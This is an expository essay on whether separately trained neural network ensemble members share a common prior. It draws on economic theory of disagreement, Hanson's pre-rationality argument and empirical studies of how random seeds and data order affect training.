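Two people want to know whether the state is A or B, and they watch the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. In the standard model they know how often each signal occurs in each state. If *a* makes up 70% of the signals in state A and 30% in state B, the long-run frequency of *a* reveals the state, and their priors stop mattering.

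Now the two people are slightly unsure how often the signal matches the state. Person 1 is 99% confident that it does so within half a percentage point of 70% of the time, and Person 2 is 99% confident that it does so within half a point of 72% of the time. Each leaves 1% for the possibility that the frequency could be anything, in which case it carries no information about the state. Person 1's prior for A is 1/3, and Person 2's is 2/3.

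Suppose *a* makes up 70% of the signals. Person 1 becomes almost certain of A. Person 2 did not expect a frequency of 70%, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If the frequency is 72%, person 2 becomes almost certain of A and person 1 stays at 1/3. No frequency convinces them both. As the 1% and the width of the ranges shrink toward zero, each person becomes sure that he will learn the truth and that the other will not, and their final beliefs remain at least 1/3 apart. This holds even if the two expected frequencies are arbitrarily close, provided the ranges do not overlap.

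People do dismiss strong evidence, as person 2 does, when it fits their assumptions badly. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that radioactive residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons program, whereas residue everywhere in the country suggests that the measurements are wrong.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, some vanishingly small uncertainty of this kind produces lasting disagreement, but not all such uncertainty does. In their leading family of examples, agreement is fragile if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and robust if it falls off fast, as in a normal distribution. They also find that beliefs can come close together and stay there for a long time, then separate again once there are enough signals for small differences in frequency to matter.

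The people in this model satisfy the condition of Blackwell and Dubins because neither rules out any frequency, so their predictions of future signals merge. They still disagree about the state because the signals alone do not determine what the signals mean. In a network, labels correspond to signals. The loss penalizes wrong label predictions but has no term for the network's assumptions about what produces the labels. Matching predictions on fresh data from the training source are good evidence that two components' label predictions have merged, but much weaker evidence about anything else we might attribute to the components. It is uncertain how far the analogy goes, because we need not describe a classifier as having a view about hidden states at all.

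### Different learning rules, different variables

Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, drops the earlier assumption that agents are Bayesian. She defines a learning rule as any function from data sets to beliefs. One agent might estimate a quantity by the mean of the data and another by the median, or two agents might fit regressions to different subsets of the attributes. A common prior is the special case in which everyone uses the same Bayesian rule. By this definition, one training algorithm run with two seeds can amount to two learning rules, because it can produce different functions from the same data.

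Liang's main example is a seller who must decide whether to pay to bring a good to market, where a buyer may take it at a fixed price. Both have seen the same record of past goods. Each good is worth either 0 or 1 and has a list of attributes, which are numbers between −1 and 1. Both know that a good is worth 1 exactly when each attribute falls in a certain range, but not what the ranges are. With a common prior, the seller would not bring the good to market, for the reasons behind the no-trade theorem. With different priors over the possible ranges, the buyer and seller can both fit every past good perfectly and still disagree about the new one.

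For goods with 10 attributes and a record of 20 past goods, Liang finds a probability of 0.99 that the data are consistent with beliefs on which going to market makes sense. In her calculation, a good is valuable only if every attribute is between −0.1 and 0.1, which is true of one ten-billionth of the possibilities. The 20 past goods will therefore almost certainly all be worthless, which is compatible both with ranges of valuable goods that include the seller's good and with ranges that exclude it. Adding goods to the record lowers the probability toward zero, while adding attributes raises it toward one. The comparison with image classifiers is loose because, although an image has vastly more than 10 attributes, ordinary images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images.

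Liang assumes that all the learning rules would reach the same belief with unlimited data. In Mailath and Samuelson (2019), *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, agents can still disagree after seeing unlimited data, because they use different variables to model the world. For example, one analyst might predict a share price from the firm's debts and profits, and another from past price movements. Each knows exactly how often the price rises for each combination of the variables in their own model, but ignores all other variables.

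A lamp with two switches, adapted from one of their examples, shows the consequence. Each switch is on half of the time, independently of the other, and the lamp lights only when both are on. Ann's model contains only switch 1. From a long record, she learns that the lamp never lights when switch 1 is off and lights half of the time when it is on. Bob's model contains only switch 2, and he learns the same about that switch. Then they both look at both switches. If switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, Ann gives the lamp a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 0. If both switches are on, the lamp is certain to light, but Ann and Bob each give it 1/2, so any average of their forecasts is also 1/2.

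Mailath and Samuelson find that this is typical. When the agents' models differ more than trivially, trading in a market does not lead them to a common belief, and the correct forecast often lies outside the range of their forecasts. Results are better when the models have enough in common, or when the crowd as a whole has enough information, in which case the average forecast comes close to the correct one.

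Ann's forecast of 1/2 is what a Bayesian with the true prior would give after seeing only switch 1. Two networks, one responding to an animal's outline and the other to the texture of its coat, can be read in the same way, as Bayesians with different private signals. Forecasts alone don't show whether an agent cannot see a variable or ignores it. The difference appears when Ann hears that Bob forecasts 0. The Bayesian would infer that switch 2 is off and also move to 0, but Ann stays at 1/2 because her model doesn't include switch 2. Members of an ordinary ensemble never receive each other's outputs, so users don't normally see whether the members resemble Ann or the Bayesian.

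Mailath and Samuelson treat different priors as a result of different models, and they require agents to have a common prior on whatever their models share. Someone who takes this view could say that two networks that rely on different features have a common prior and disagree because their models differ. But the common prior then loses most of its consequences, since agents like Ann and Bob can know each other's forecasts and still disagree.

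### Three candidates for a network's prior

A network's prior before training is not the same as its prior before the current input, and the first of these is itself ambiguous. That leaves three candidates:

- the distribution from which the initialization procedure samples the starting weights, which, together with the architecture, induces a function-space prior, meaning a distribution over input-output functions before training;
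- the particular draw, that is, the starting weights that one seed produced and the single function they compute;
- the trained function, which the network brings to each new input.

Ensemble members with the same architecture and initialization procedure have the same function-space prior. They normally start as different draws from that prior, so their trained functions may differ. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are more closely related, because they start fine-tuning with the same trained function.

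Ordinary training takes a single draw from the function-space prior and adjusts its weights step by step. It doesn't condition the prior on the data, which would give every member the same posterior, whatever its seed. Suppose half of all draws lead to networks that classify by shape, and half to networks that classify by color. A Bayesian who gave the two rules equal odds would assign a blue square a 0.5 probability of belonging to each class, but each trained network might output something close to 0 or 1. Trained members can therefore disagree strongly even when they share a function-space prior.

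If two networks differ only because their starting weights were drawn at random, they do not differ in their information about whether blue squares are positive. A defender of Harsanyi might count the draw as information, because one network has starting weights that another lacks, which looks formally like a private signal. But the output of a random number generator is independent of whether blue squares are positive, so a Bayesian who conditioned on it would not change any probability about them.

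### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Robin Hanson uses this thought to argue for common priors. He imagines a brain probe that alters a person's prior at random, and expects that the victim would wish to reverse the alteration. He uses this case to suggest that not all causes of a prior are equally rational. A person who knows where her prior came from should have a prior consistent with that knowledge.

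The standard model has no room for such reasoning, because it treats everyone's prior as common knowledge and leaves no one uncertain about which priors people might have had. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage at which an agent does not yet know who will get which prior. The agent's beliefs at that stage are a pre-prior, qᵢ, which covers both ordinary events and the assignment of priors. His pre-rationality condition is

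qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E).

An agent's prior should equal its pre-prior conditioned on the agents having received these particular priors. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

The right side of the condition contains only the agent's own prior, so she must regard other people's priors as irrelevant to E once she knows her own. She must also believe that her prior about E would have been different only in circumstances where the probability of E was different. Hanson summarizes this attitude as "my prior had special origins". If two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is finite, each must believe that the process that formed his own prior tracked the size of the universe, and that the process that formed the other's did not, except insofar as it tracked his own prior.

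It is hard to believe this about genes. Suppose there were a gene for optimism and you inherited it while your sister did not. By Mendel's rules it could as easily have gone the other way, and which of you got it has nothing to do with whether optimism is warranted. (You learned about Mendel long after you acquired your prior, but Hanson shows that the results still hold when one conditions everything on such background knowledge.)

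Seeds are an even cleaner case than genes, since engineers use a random number generator precisely because its output is unrelated to the data. Let E be the event that the shape rule is the right one. Member 1 has a prior of 0.9 for E and member 2 has 0.1, only because of their seeds. For member 1, pre-rationality requires

q₁(E | p₁ gives 0.9, p₂ gives 0.1) = 0.9 and q₁(E | p₁ gives 0.1, p₂ gives 0.9) = 0.1.

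The two conditions differ only in which member got which seed. If the generator is unrelated to E, the two probabilities on the left must be equal, so they cannot be 0.9 and 0.1. A member that knew all this would have no reason to favor its own prior over the other's. To be pre-rational, the two members would have to give E the same probability.

Even if one accepts the argument, agents who disagree about how their priors came about can keep different priors, which explains the title of Hanson's paper. The argument also doesn't rule out a bias that all the agents share. Hanson allows that people may rely on attitudes that are average for the species, and similarly, members whose architecture inclined them all toward color could remain pre-rational.

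### Objections to pre-rationality

Wei Dai tested the condition on a simple AI. Its programmer flips one coin to decide whether the AI will believe that a second coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4. To satisfy the condition, the AI would have to believe that the two coins are correlated, but the programmer tells it that they are not. So the AI cannot be pre-rational while it keeps its prior, although that prior breaks no law of probability. In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Wei Dai complains that Hanson defines the goal without explaining how an agent that falls short of it should change. He offers a partial answer for this case, which is that the AI and the version with the opposite prior are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, and only 0.5, the other would move to the same number.

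Wei Dai also worries that the argument may prove too much. Our values come from accidents of birth as much as our priors do. If we should reason as though we had learned our priors as news, perhaps we should treat our values the same way, and then everyone ought to have the same values. He considers this close to a refutation. Hanson replied in the comments that beliefs are about the world, so they should not change when only you change, whereas values are about you. I find no equivalent problem for ensemble members that share one loss. But Hanson's reply depends on separating beliefs from values, which an agent's choices alone don't let us do. As he notes, one can rescale an agent's probabilities and utilities together and leave every decision the same.

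In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises the more basic difficulty that real agents have no pre-prior. A theorist adds one to an agent's beliefs to state the condition, so it is unclear why the agent should meet that condition. Demski still shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with the coin-flip robot. He imagines cosmic rays occasionally altering a robot's beliefs. The robot's designers could give it a prior that leads it to repair the damage when it finds evidence of a hit. This looks like an ordinary update that makes the robot pre-rational, but he does not know how to extend it to a general rule.

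Readers of Demski's post disagreed about whether averaging arbitrary priors helps. One said that an average of garbage is still garbage, and another replied that averaging reduces the variance of the error without adding bias. Each was partly right, as the two ensemble members show. If a forecast is scored by its squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the shape rule is correct and 0 if it is not, a lower score is better. When a coin flip decides whether a member forecasts 0.9 or 0.1, its expected score is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, whichever rule is correct. The average of the two forecasts, 0.5, always scores 0.25, which is better, though it contains no information about the rule.

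If a member already assigns a probability of 0.9, then by its own probabilities keeping that forecast has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and moving to 0.5 would worsen its expected score. Averaging is attractive to someone who considers the seeds before knowing which one produced which forecast. Hanson's condition in effect requires every agent to take that earlier point of view, and the central dispute is whether rationality requires this.

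Hanson's argument concerns what a reasoner should do, and training need not make networks do it. Gradient descent has no step that identifies the starting weights as arbitrary and corrects for them, and when two rules fit the training data equally well, the loss does not penalize differences produced by the seed. Evidence that initial weights have lasting effects would therefore not count against Hanson's argument. The person who runs an ensemble can still follow his advice by averaging the members' forecasts. If she knows that the seeds were arbitrary and has no test results that favor one member, she has no reason to trust one more than another.

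## Random initialization and data order

Two ensemble members with the same architecture and training examples can still differ in their starting weights and in the order they process the examples. The random weights are not evidence about the world, and neither is the order, since a Bayesian who receives independent examples reaches the same posterior in any order. Whether the members end up with the same beliefs depends on how much of these differences training erases.

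### How random weights define a prior over functions

One of the simplest networks has one input x and the output f(x) = wx + b. If the initialization procedure draws w and b independently from a standard normal distribution, each seed gives a different straight line, and the resulting probability distribution over lines is the network's function-space prior. This prior makes very steep lines unlikely and gives curves no probability. Under it, the covariance of the outputs at x and x′ is xx′ + 1, so the outputs at 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.95, while the outputs at 1 and −1 are uncorrelated.

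A realistic network can compute nonlinear functions, and their distribution over random initializations usually has no simple formula. The distribution becomes simple when the layers are very wide, because each output is a sum of many small random contributions and approaches a normal distribution. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe the limit as a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its mean is zero, so a covariance function C(x, x′) describes it completely.

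C depends on the architecture and the scale of the random weights but not on the seed, which only determines which function a member starts with.

### What remains of the initial function after training

When gradient descent with very small steps trains a network on a single example, with input x₁, target y and squared-error loss, each step moves the output at x₁ toward y. The same change in the weights moves the output at any other input x by K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁) times as much, where K is the neural tangent kernel. K measures how far the outputs at two inputs depend on the same weights. To calculate K(x, x′), one multiplies the sensitivities of the outputs at x and x′ to each weight, then adds up these products over all the weights.

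In an ordinary network K varies with the seed and changes during training. In the limit of infinite width it does neither, so the ratio stays constant. By the time the output at x₁ has moved from its initial value f₀(x₁) to y, the output at x has moved by the ratio times that distance. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, review the general result for a set of training inputs X with targets y:

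f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀(X) lists the initial outputs on the training inputs, and the inverse matrix K(X, X)⁻¹ keeps near-duplicates among those inputs from counting twice. At a training input, f₀ cancels and the output equals the target. At an input where K(x, X) is close to zero, training hardly changes the output, so it stays close to f₀(x). Such inputs are far from the training data as measured by K, though they might not look unusual to a person.

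Suppose the target is 1 and the kernel ratio at a test input is 0.1. Member A starts with an output of 0.5 at the training input and 0.6 at the test input. Training raises its output at the test input by 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, to 0.65. Member B starts with −0.5 and −0.4, so training raises its output at the test input by 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15, to −0.25. The last row of the table shows a second test input with the same initial outputs but a ratio of 0.9.

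| Input | Member A | Member B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training input, before training | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Training input, after training | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test input, before training | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Test input, after training, ratio 0.1 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.9 |
| Test input, after training, ratio 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 |

Both members fit the training example perfectly, but training has removed only a tenth of the gap between their outputs at the first test input. If the outputs are estimates of some quantity, they allow an agreeable bet, because a contract that pays the value of the quantity and is priced at 0.20 would be worth buying on A's estimate and worth selling on B's.

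The gap does not depend on the target. If the target were −1, the two outputs at the first test input would be 0.45 and −0.45, still 0.9 apart. In the wide limit, then, the labels determine the members' average output but not their spread around it, which is determined by the training inputs and the initial functions.

This formula does not cover most classifiers, which have finite width and usually train on the logarithmic loss. Kobayashi and colleagues study finite-width networks under squared loss. At finite width, K differs from seed to seed, which adds a second source of disagreement among the members. Even if every member's initial output were zero everywhere, each would generalize slightly differently from the training examples. The resulting variance shrinks in proportion to one over the width, so in very wide networks the initial function accounts for nearly all the disagreement.

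### Ensemble members as samples from a posterior

The formula resembles a method for sampling from a Bayesian posterior, which draws f₀ from a Gaussian process with covariance C and then applies the formula with C in place of K. If the targets contain no noise, the result is an exact posterior sample. A wide network also starts from a draw with covariance C, but training corrects this draw using K. He and colleagues explain that the members of an ordinary ensemble are therefore not posterior samples unless C and K are multiples of each other.

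For example, suppose the initial outputs at x₁ and x each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Let K be 2 when either input is paired with itself and 0.6 when the two are paired with each other, and let the target at x₁ be 1.

| Distribution of the output at x | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior from a prior with covariance C | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Posterior from a prior with covariance K | 0.3 | 1.82 |
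| Ordinary ensemble | 0.3 | 0.79 |

The ordinary ensemble has the same mean as the second posterior but less than half its variance. One solution is to train only the last layer, which makes K equal to C but leaves every earlier layer at its random initial values. He and colleagues instead train all the layers and add to each member a random function that training does not change. This function supplies the missing variance, so each member starts as a draw with covariance K and ends as a sample from the second posterior. They prove that in the infinite-width limit this ensemble makes more cautious predictions than an ordinary one.

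Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) had already added fixed random functions to ensembles in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, to encourage exploration in systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. If such a system has not yet found a reward, the members of an ordinary ensemble may all learn to predict zero everywhere, so nothing prompts it to explore. The random functions keep the members' predictions different where there are no data.

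Osband and colleagues prove that this method gives exact posterior samples for linear models with normal priors and normal noise, provided that each member trains on targets with fresh noise added. Suppose an unknown number θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement with noise of variance 1 gives the value 1. The posterior then has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Each member draws a number θ̃ from the prior, adds noise to the measurement to get ỹ, and chooses θ to minimize

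(ỹ − θ)² + (θ̃ − θ)².

The solution is the average of ỹ and θ̃, which has mean 0.5 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, as in the posterior. Without the added noise, or without the draw from the prior, the variance would be 0.25. The proof does not hold for nonlinear networks of finite width, where the method is an approximation.

Random network distillation is a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs that takes little compute. An engineer trains one network to copy the outputs of a randomly initialized target network on the training inputs, and treats a large copying error on a new input as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that in the wide limit, when the networks have m outputs, half the mean squared copying error has the same distribution as the sample variance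 of an ensemble with m + 1 members. This holds because subtracting one trained member from another cancels the labels and leaves the difference between two random functions after training has removed that difference at the training inputs. The copying error is the same kind of difference. In this idealized setting, even before the training data are labeled, one could estimate how much two members will disagree about an input. Zanger and colleagues also construct a target network that makes the errors match the spread of a Bayesian posterior.

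Even when the members are exact samples from one posterior, they do not each hold that posterior. In the second row of the table, the posterior has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.35. Two agents who held it would both estimate 0.3 and would have no reason to bet, but two samples from it might easily be 1.6 and −1.0. Under the posterior, the estimate 0.3 has an expected squared error of 1.82, and a random sample has twice that. Each member resembles someone who picks one hypothesis at random and treats it as certain. Osband and colleagues use the members this way in a system that chooses one at random for each episode and acts on its predictions throughout, which makes the system explore. Only the ensemble as a whole approximates a Bayesian, so a Bayesian reading of ensembles does not give their members a common prior.

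### Seed-specific preferences in language models

The wide-network theory predicts that traces of the initial function survive on inputs unlike the training data. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of such traces in transformers, the architecture of most large language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Li and colleagues gave untrained transformers strings of random tokens and recorded the top prediction for each string. The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, so if the predictions were spread evenly, each token would be the top prediction for about 0.002% of strings.

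With one random seed, a model with 1.2 billion weights and a design similar to GPT-2 ranked the same token first for 10.2% of strings of 1,024 tokens. With another seed, it ranked a different token first for 6.35% of them. Each seed's top token stayed the same for shorter strings. The models had identical token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model), so the difference must have come from the other random weights. The effect depends heavily on the architecture. In a small model built like Meta's LLaMA-2, the token most often ranked first held that rank for less than 0.1% of strings, and that token changed with string length.

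Li and colleagues trace the preference to the activation function, which a network applies to the numbers passing through it. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. With no negative numbers, the outputs for unrelated inputs tend to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues prove that after one random ReLU layer, two independent inputs have an expected cosine similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. With more layers, the similarity approaches 1. With tanh, an activation function that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, the expected similarity stays at 0.

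Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, then strengthens the effect. In an untrained model it roughly averages over the tokens in the string. If a fraction 1/π of each token's squared length lies in the common direction, averaging T tokens keeps that part and divides the rest by T. The similarity between two strings becomes

(1/π) / (1/π + (1 − 1/π)/T) = T/(T + π − 1),

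which is 0.98 for 128 tokens. The common direction depends on the random weights, and the token whose embedding lies closest to it tends to get the highest score. In 76% of 100 untrained models, that token was also the model's most frequent prediction.

Li and colleagues tested whether the bias survives training by comparing models' final hidden layers, the last internal values before the token scores, on random inputs. They trained four small LLaMA-style models from different seeds on the same text in the same order. Each trained model was significantly correlated with its own untrained version. None of four comparisons with a different model's untrained version showed a correlation that met their threshold of p < 0.01. Training on the same data in the same order had not made these seed-specific patterns converge. The method also linked Llama-2-7B to Code Llama, which was made by training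 Llama-2-7B on another 500 billion tokens. That comparison began with a trained model, so it does not isolate the effect of the random initial weights.

The fingerprint is good evidence that the seed's effect survives training, but weak evidence that the trained models have different beliefs. The correlation with the initial model is small, and random strings of tokens are unlike anything in the training text. Li and colleagues looked at the hidden layer because training acts directly on the token predictions and could mask the bias in them. Two models might have different fingerprints and still give nearly the same probabilities for the next word of an ordinary sentence.

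### Forgetting the scale of the initial weights

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, appear at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and varied the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5. They averaged the test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale and used the difference between the best and worst averages to measure how much the initialization still affected the trained network.

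The spread was 26.5 percentage points under ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate (small steps) and batches of 128 images. Accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although accuracy on the training images was at least 99.5% at every scale. Extending training to 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, left the spread almost unchanged. The spread was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon, three optimizers that transform the gradient before each step. Under a well-tuned recipe with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images, the spread was 0.0 points and accuracy was 94.2%.

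Weight decay is the simplest example of how training can erase the influence of the initial conditions. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is 0.01% and nothing else acts on the weights, about 37% of a starting weight remains after 10,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 100,000. Das and colleagues argue that the loss depends on the accumulated strength of such effects. For weight decay, this is its strength multiplied by the sum of all the step sizes. For the noise from small batches, it is the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size, which helps explain why the influence of the initial conditions fades more slowly with larger batches. On this account, that influence lasts longest when steps are very small and there is little noise. The wide-network formula applies in the same setting, so the low-learning-rate result fits the theory.

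The two papers vary different things and can both be right. Das and colleagues change the scale of the weights and average over seeds, so they do not test which function a particular seed produces. Two networks with 94.2% accuracy each misclassify 5.8% of the test images. If they misclassify different images, they disagree on 11.6% of the test set despite having the same accuracy. Finding zero spread in accuracy across scales would not reveal this disagreement. Conversely, a model could keep a detectable fingerprint even if the scale of its starting weights did not affect its accuracy. Das and colleagues also studied small image networks, so their results may not carry over to language models.

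### Why the order of the examples matters

Gradient descent usually computes each step from a batch of examples rather than from the whole data set. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction that would reduce the average loss, and changing the order of the examples changes the batches and their noise. Order can affect even a very simple learner. For example, an estimate that starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each number it receives ends at 0.5 after receiving 0 and then 1, but at 0.25 after receiving 1 and then 0. A Bayesian estimating the mean of independent measurements would get the same answer in either order.

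In this example, the last number has the most influence. In neural networks, early differences can matter more, because the loss has many separate minima. The loss (θ² − 1)², for instance, is lowest at θ = 1 and θ = −1. Gradient descent with small steps leads from 0.001 to 1 and from −0.001 to −1, so a tiny difference near the start determines which minimum it reaches. Once θ has reached 0.5, a change of the same size no longer affects the result.

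Jonathan Frankle and colleagues looked for this pattern in real networks in 2020. They made two copies of a partly trained network and continued training them with different batch orders and other random choices. They then averaged the two networks' weights in different proportions and measured how far the loss rose between them, a rise called a loss barrier. If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is at least 1.4 and the two have settled in separate basins. Copies made very early in training ended with barriers between them, but copies made after an initial period of instability stayed in the same basin despite the different random choices. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and extends it.

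Kwok and colleagues removed the noise by giving both copies the same weights, batches and random choices. They then changed one copy slightly at a chosen point in training and let both train on. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. The same change had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

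Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between their weights, because reordering the units of a hidden layer doesn't change the output. Kwok and colleagues tried to realign the units, but the barriers remained. They also found that networks with higher barriers between them had less similar internal representations. They take this as a sign that the networks differ in function, though they acknowledge that a better alignment method might reduce the barriers.

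Under the wide-network formula, a small change in the initial function leads to a similarly small change in the trained function, but in this experiment two networks that start out almost identical end up far apart. Wide, shallow networks were the most stable that Kwok and colleagues tested, as expected if very wide networks behave nearly as the formula describes, but even they were unstable at the start of training. For networks of ordinary width, having the same starting weights therefore does not guarantee the same result, and any small early disturbance can have lasting effects.

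### Separating weights from order

Researchers compare the effects of starting weights and data order by giving each its own random seed, so they can vary one while keeping the other fixed. Jesse Dodge and colleagues did this in 2020 when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), they found that each factor alone significantly affected performance and that the two effects were comparable in size.

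Later experiments had similar results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on language models with 300 million weights, with five models per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures how much a score of image quality varies between training runs of image generators. Varying only the initial weights reproduced 67% of the full spread, varying only the data order reproduced 51%, and varying only the random noise added during training reproduced 77%.

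If the sources had separate effects that added up, the variances from each one alone would sum to the total variance. They sum to about 1.6 times the total for the language models and 1.3 times for the image generators. The first figure is rough because there are so few language models, but both suggest that the sources' effects overlap. Such overlap would be expected if training amplifies early differences whatever their cause, because once one source has made the runs diverge, a second adds little variance. *The FID Lottery* finds that runs diverge even with all their seeds fixed, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and so round them differently. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their size, although the quality scores were nearly the same.

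Initial weights and data order could leave different kinds of trace even if they cause similar amounts of variation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for such traces in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the preference, which is called subliminal learning. An earlier theoretical account suggested that this requires the teacher and student to have the same initial weights. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

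| Pythia models with 160 million weights | Runs that beat every control |
|---|---|
| Same model | 97% |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% |
| Both different | 19% |

In these models, those with the same initial weights still had something in common when their data order differed, while having the same order made no clear difference. The pattern did not recur in the OLMo family, where the researchers varied the training text instead of its order. The share was 37% for models with the same initial weights and different text, 48% for different weights and the same text, and 37% when both differed. When students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities instead of from its numbers, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. The Pythia result may therefore be specific to one small model and one method.

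*PolyPythias* (2025) publicly released many training runs of the Pythia models, including variants meant to differ only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues also found that these variants did not use different initialization seeds, so they had to train their own. This casts doubt on the suggestion in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) that data order causes somewhat more variation than initialization, because that comparison appears to use the faulty variants.

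### Whether the variation is harmless

Keller Jordan argued in 2023 that variation between training runs is largely harmless, because runs with different test scores may be equally good on fresh data. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images, and every run classifies 9,000 of them correctly. Each run has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. The average accuracy is 95%, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 percentage points between runs. On a million fresh images of the same kind, the standard deviation would be only about 0.016 points. An engineer who kept the run with the highest test score would therefore be selecting mostly for luck on that test set.

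Some variation may even be desirable. Suppose half of the images with a certain blurred outline show dogs. If every member of an ensemble answers confidently, their answers can match the true frequency only if half of them answer "dog" and the other half don't.

But variation that doesn't reduce accuracy can still matter for a common prior. In the example, if there are only two classes, two equally good runs disagree on about 500 of the 10,000 test images (5%). An engineer choosing between the runs can ignore these disagreements, but they are what matters for judging whether the runs have a common prior.

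The argument is also weaker for out-of-distribution inputs, where the choice of seed can make one model more accurate than another. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* compares models trained with three data orders and five sets of initial weights. Both factors affected accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs by similar amounts, but neither affected accuracy on inputs like the training data.

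## Where separately trained ensemble members agree and disagree

The developers of the Pythia language models published each model's weights at many points in its training, so researchers can track closely how agreement develops. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size they used five runs trained on the same collection of English text with different seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the order of the text.

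A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so one can compare whole forecasts and not only top choices. The measure here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is the extra loss that a member with forecast p expects, by its own probabilities, if it uses the other member's forecast q instead. When two members give a yes-or-no event probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.18. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over a sample of 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

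They preferred this measure to correlation, which earlier studies used, because correlation can be close to zero even when two models' forecasts are nearly the same. For example, two untrained models both spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, but their small random deviations from an even spread are unrelated.

### Growing apart while improving

The divergence between seeds went through four phases.

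| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models' outputs resemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | The overall frequency of each token, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Predictions that begin to use the context |
| 2,000 onward | Falls slowly in the larger models | Predictions that make more use of distant context |

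The sharp rise ended after 1.4% of the 143,000 training steps. The loss fell throughout training, so during the third phase each member was getting better at predicting the text while becoming less like the others.

For example, suppose two words are equally common overall. In half of all sentences the topic indicates which of them comes next, and in the other half the grammar does. Each cue is right 90% of the time. Two members that have learned only the overall frequencies give each word 0.5 everywhere, so their divergence is zero and their average loss is 0.69 each. If one member then learns to use the topic and the other learns to use the grammar, each gives the indicated word 0.9 in the half where its cue applies and 0.5 in the rest. Each member's loss falls to 0.51, but the divergence between them rises to 0.44.

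Both members in this example are calibrated, so a common prior can still account for their forecasts if we treat the two cues as private signals. Growing divergence between two members is therefore not evidence that they have different priors. The real models might rely on different cues, as these members do, or they might draw different conclusions from the same cues. The average divergence would not distinguish these cases.

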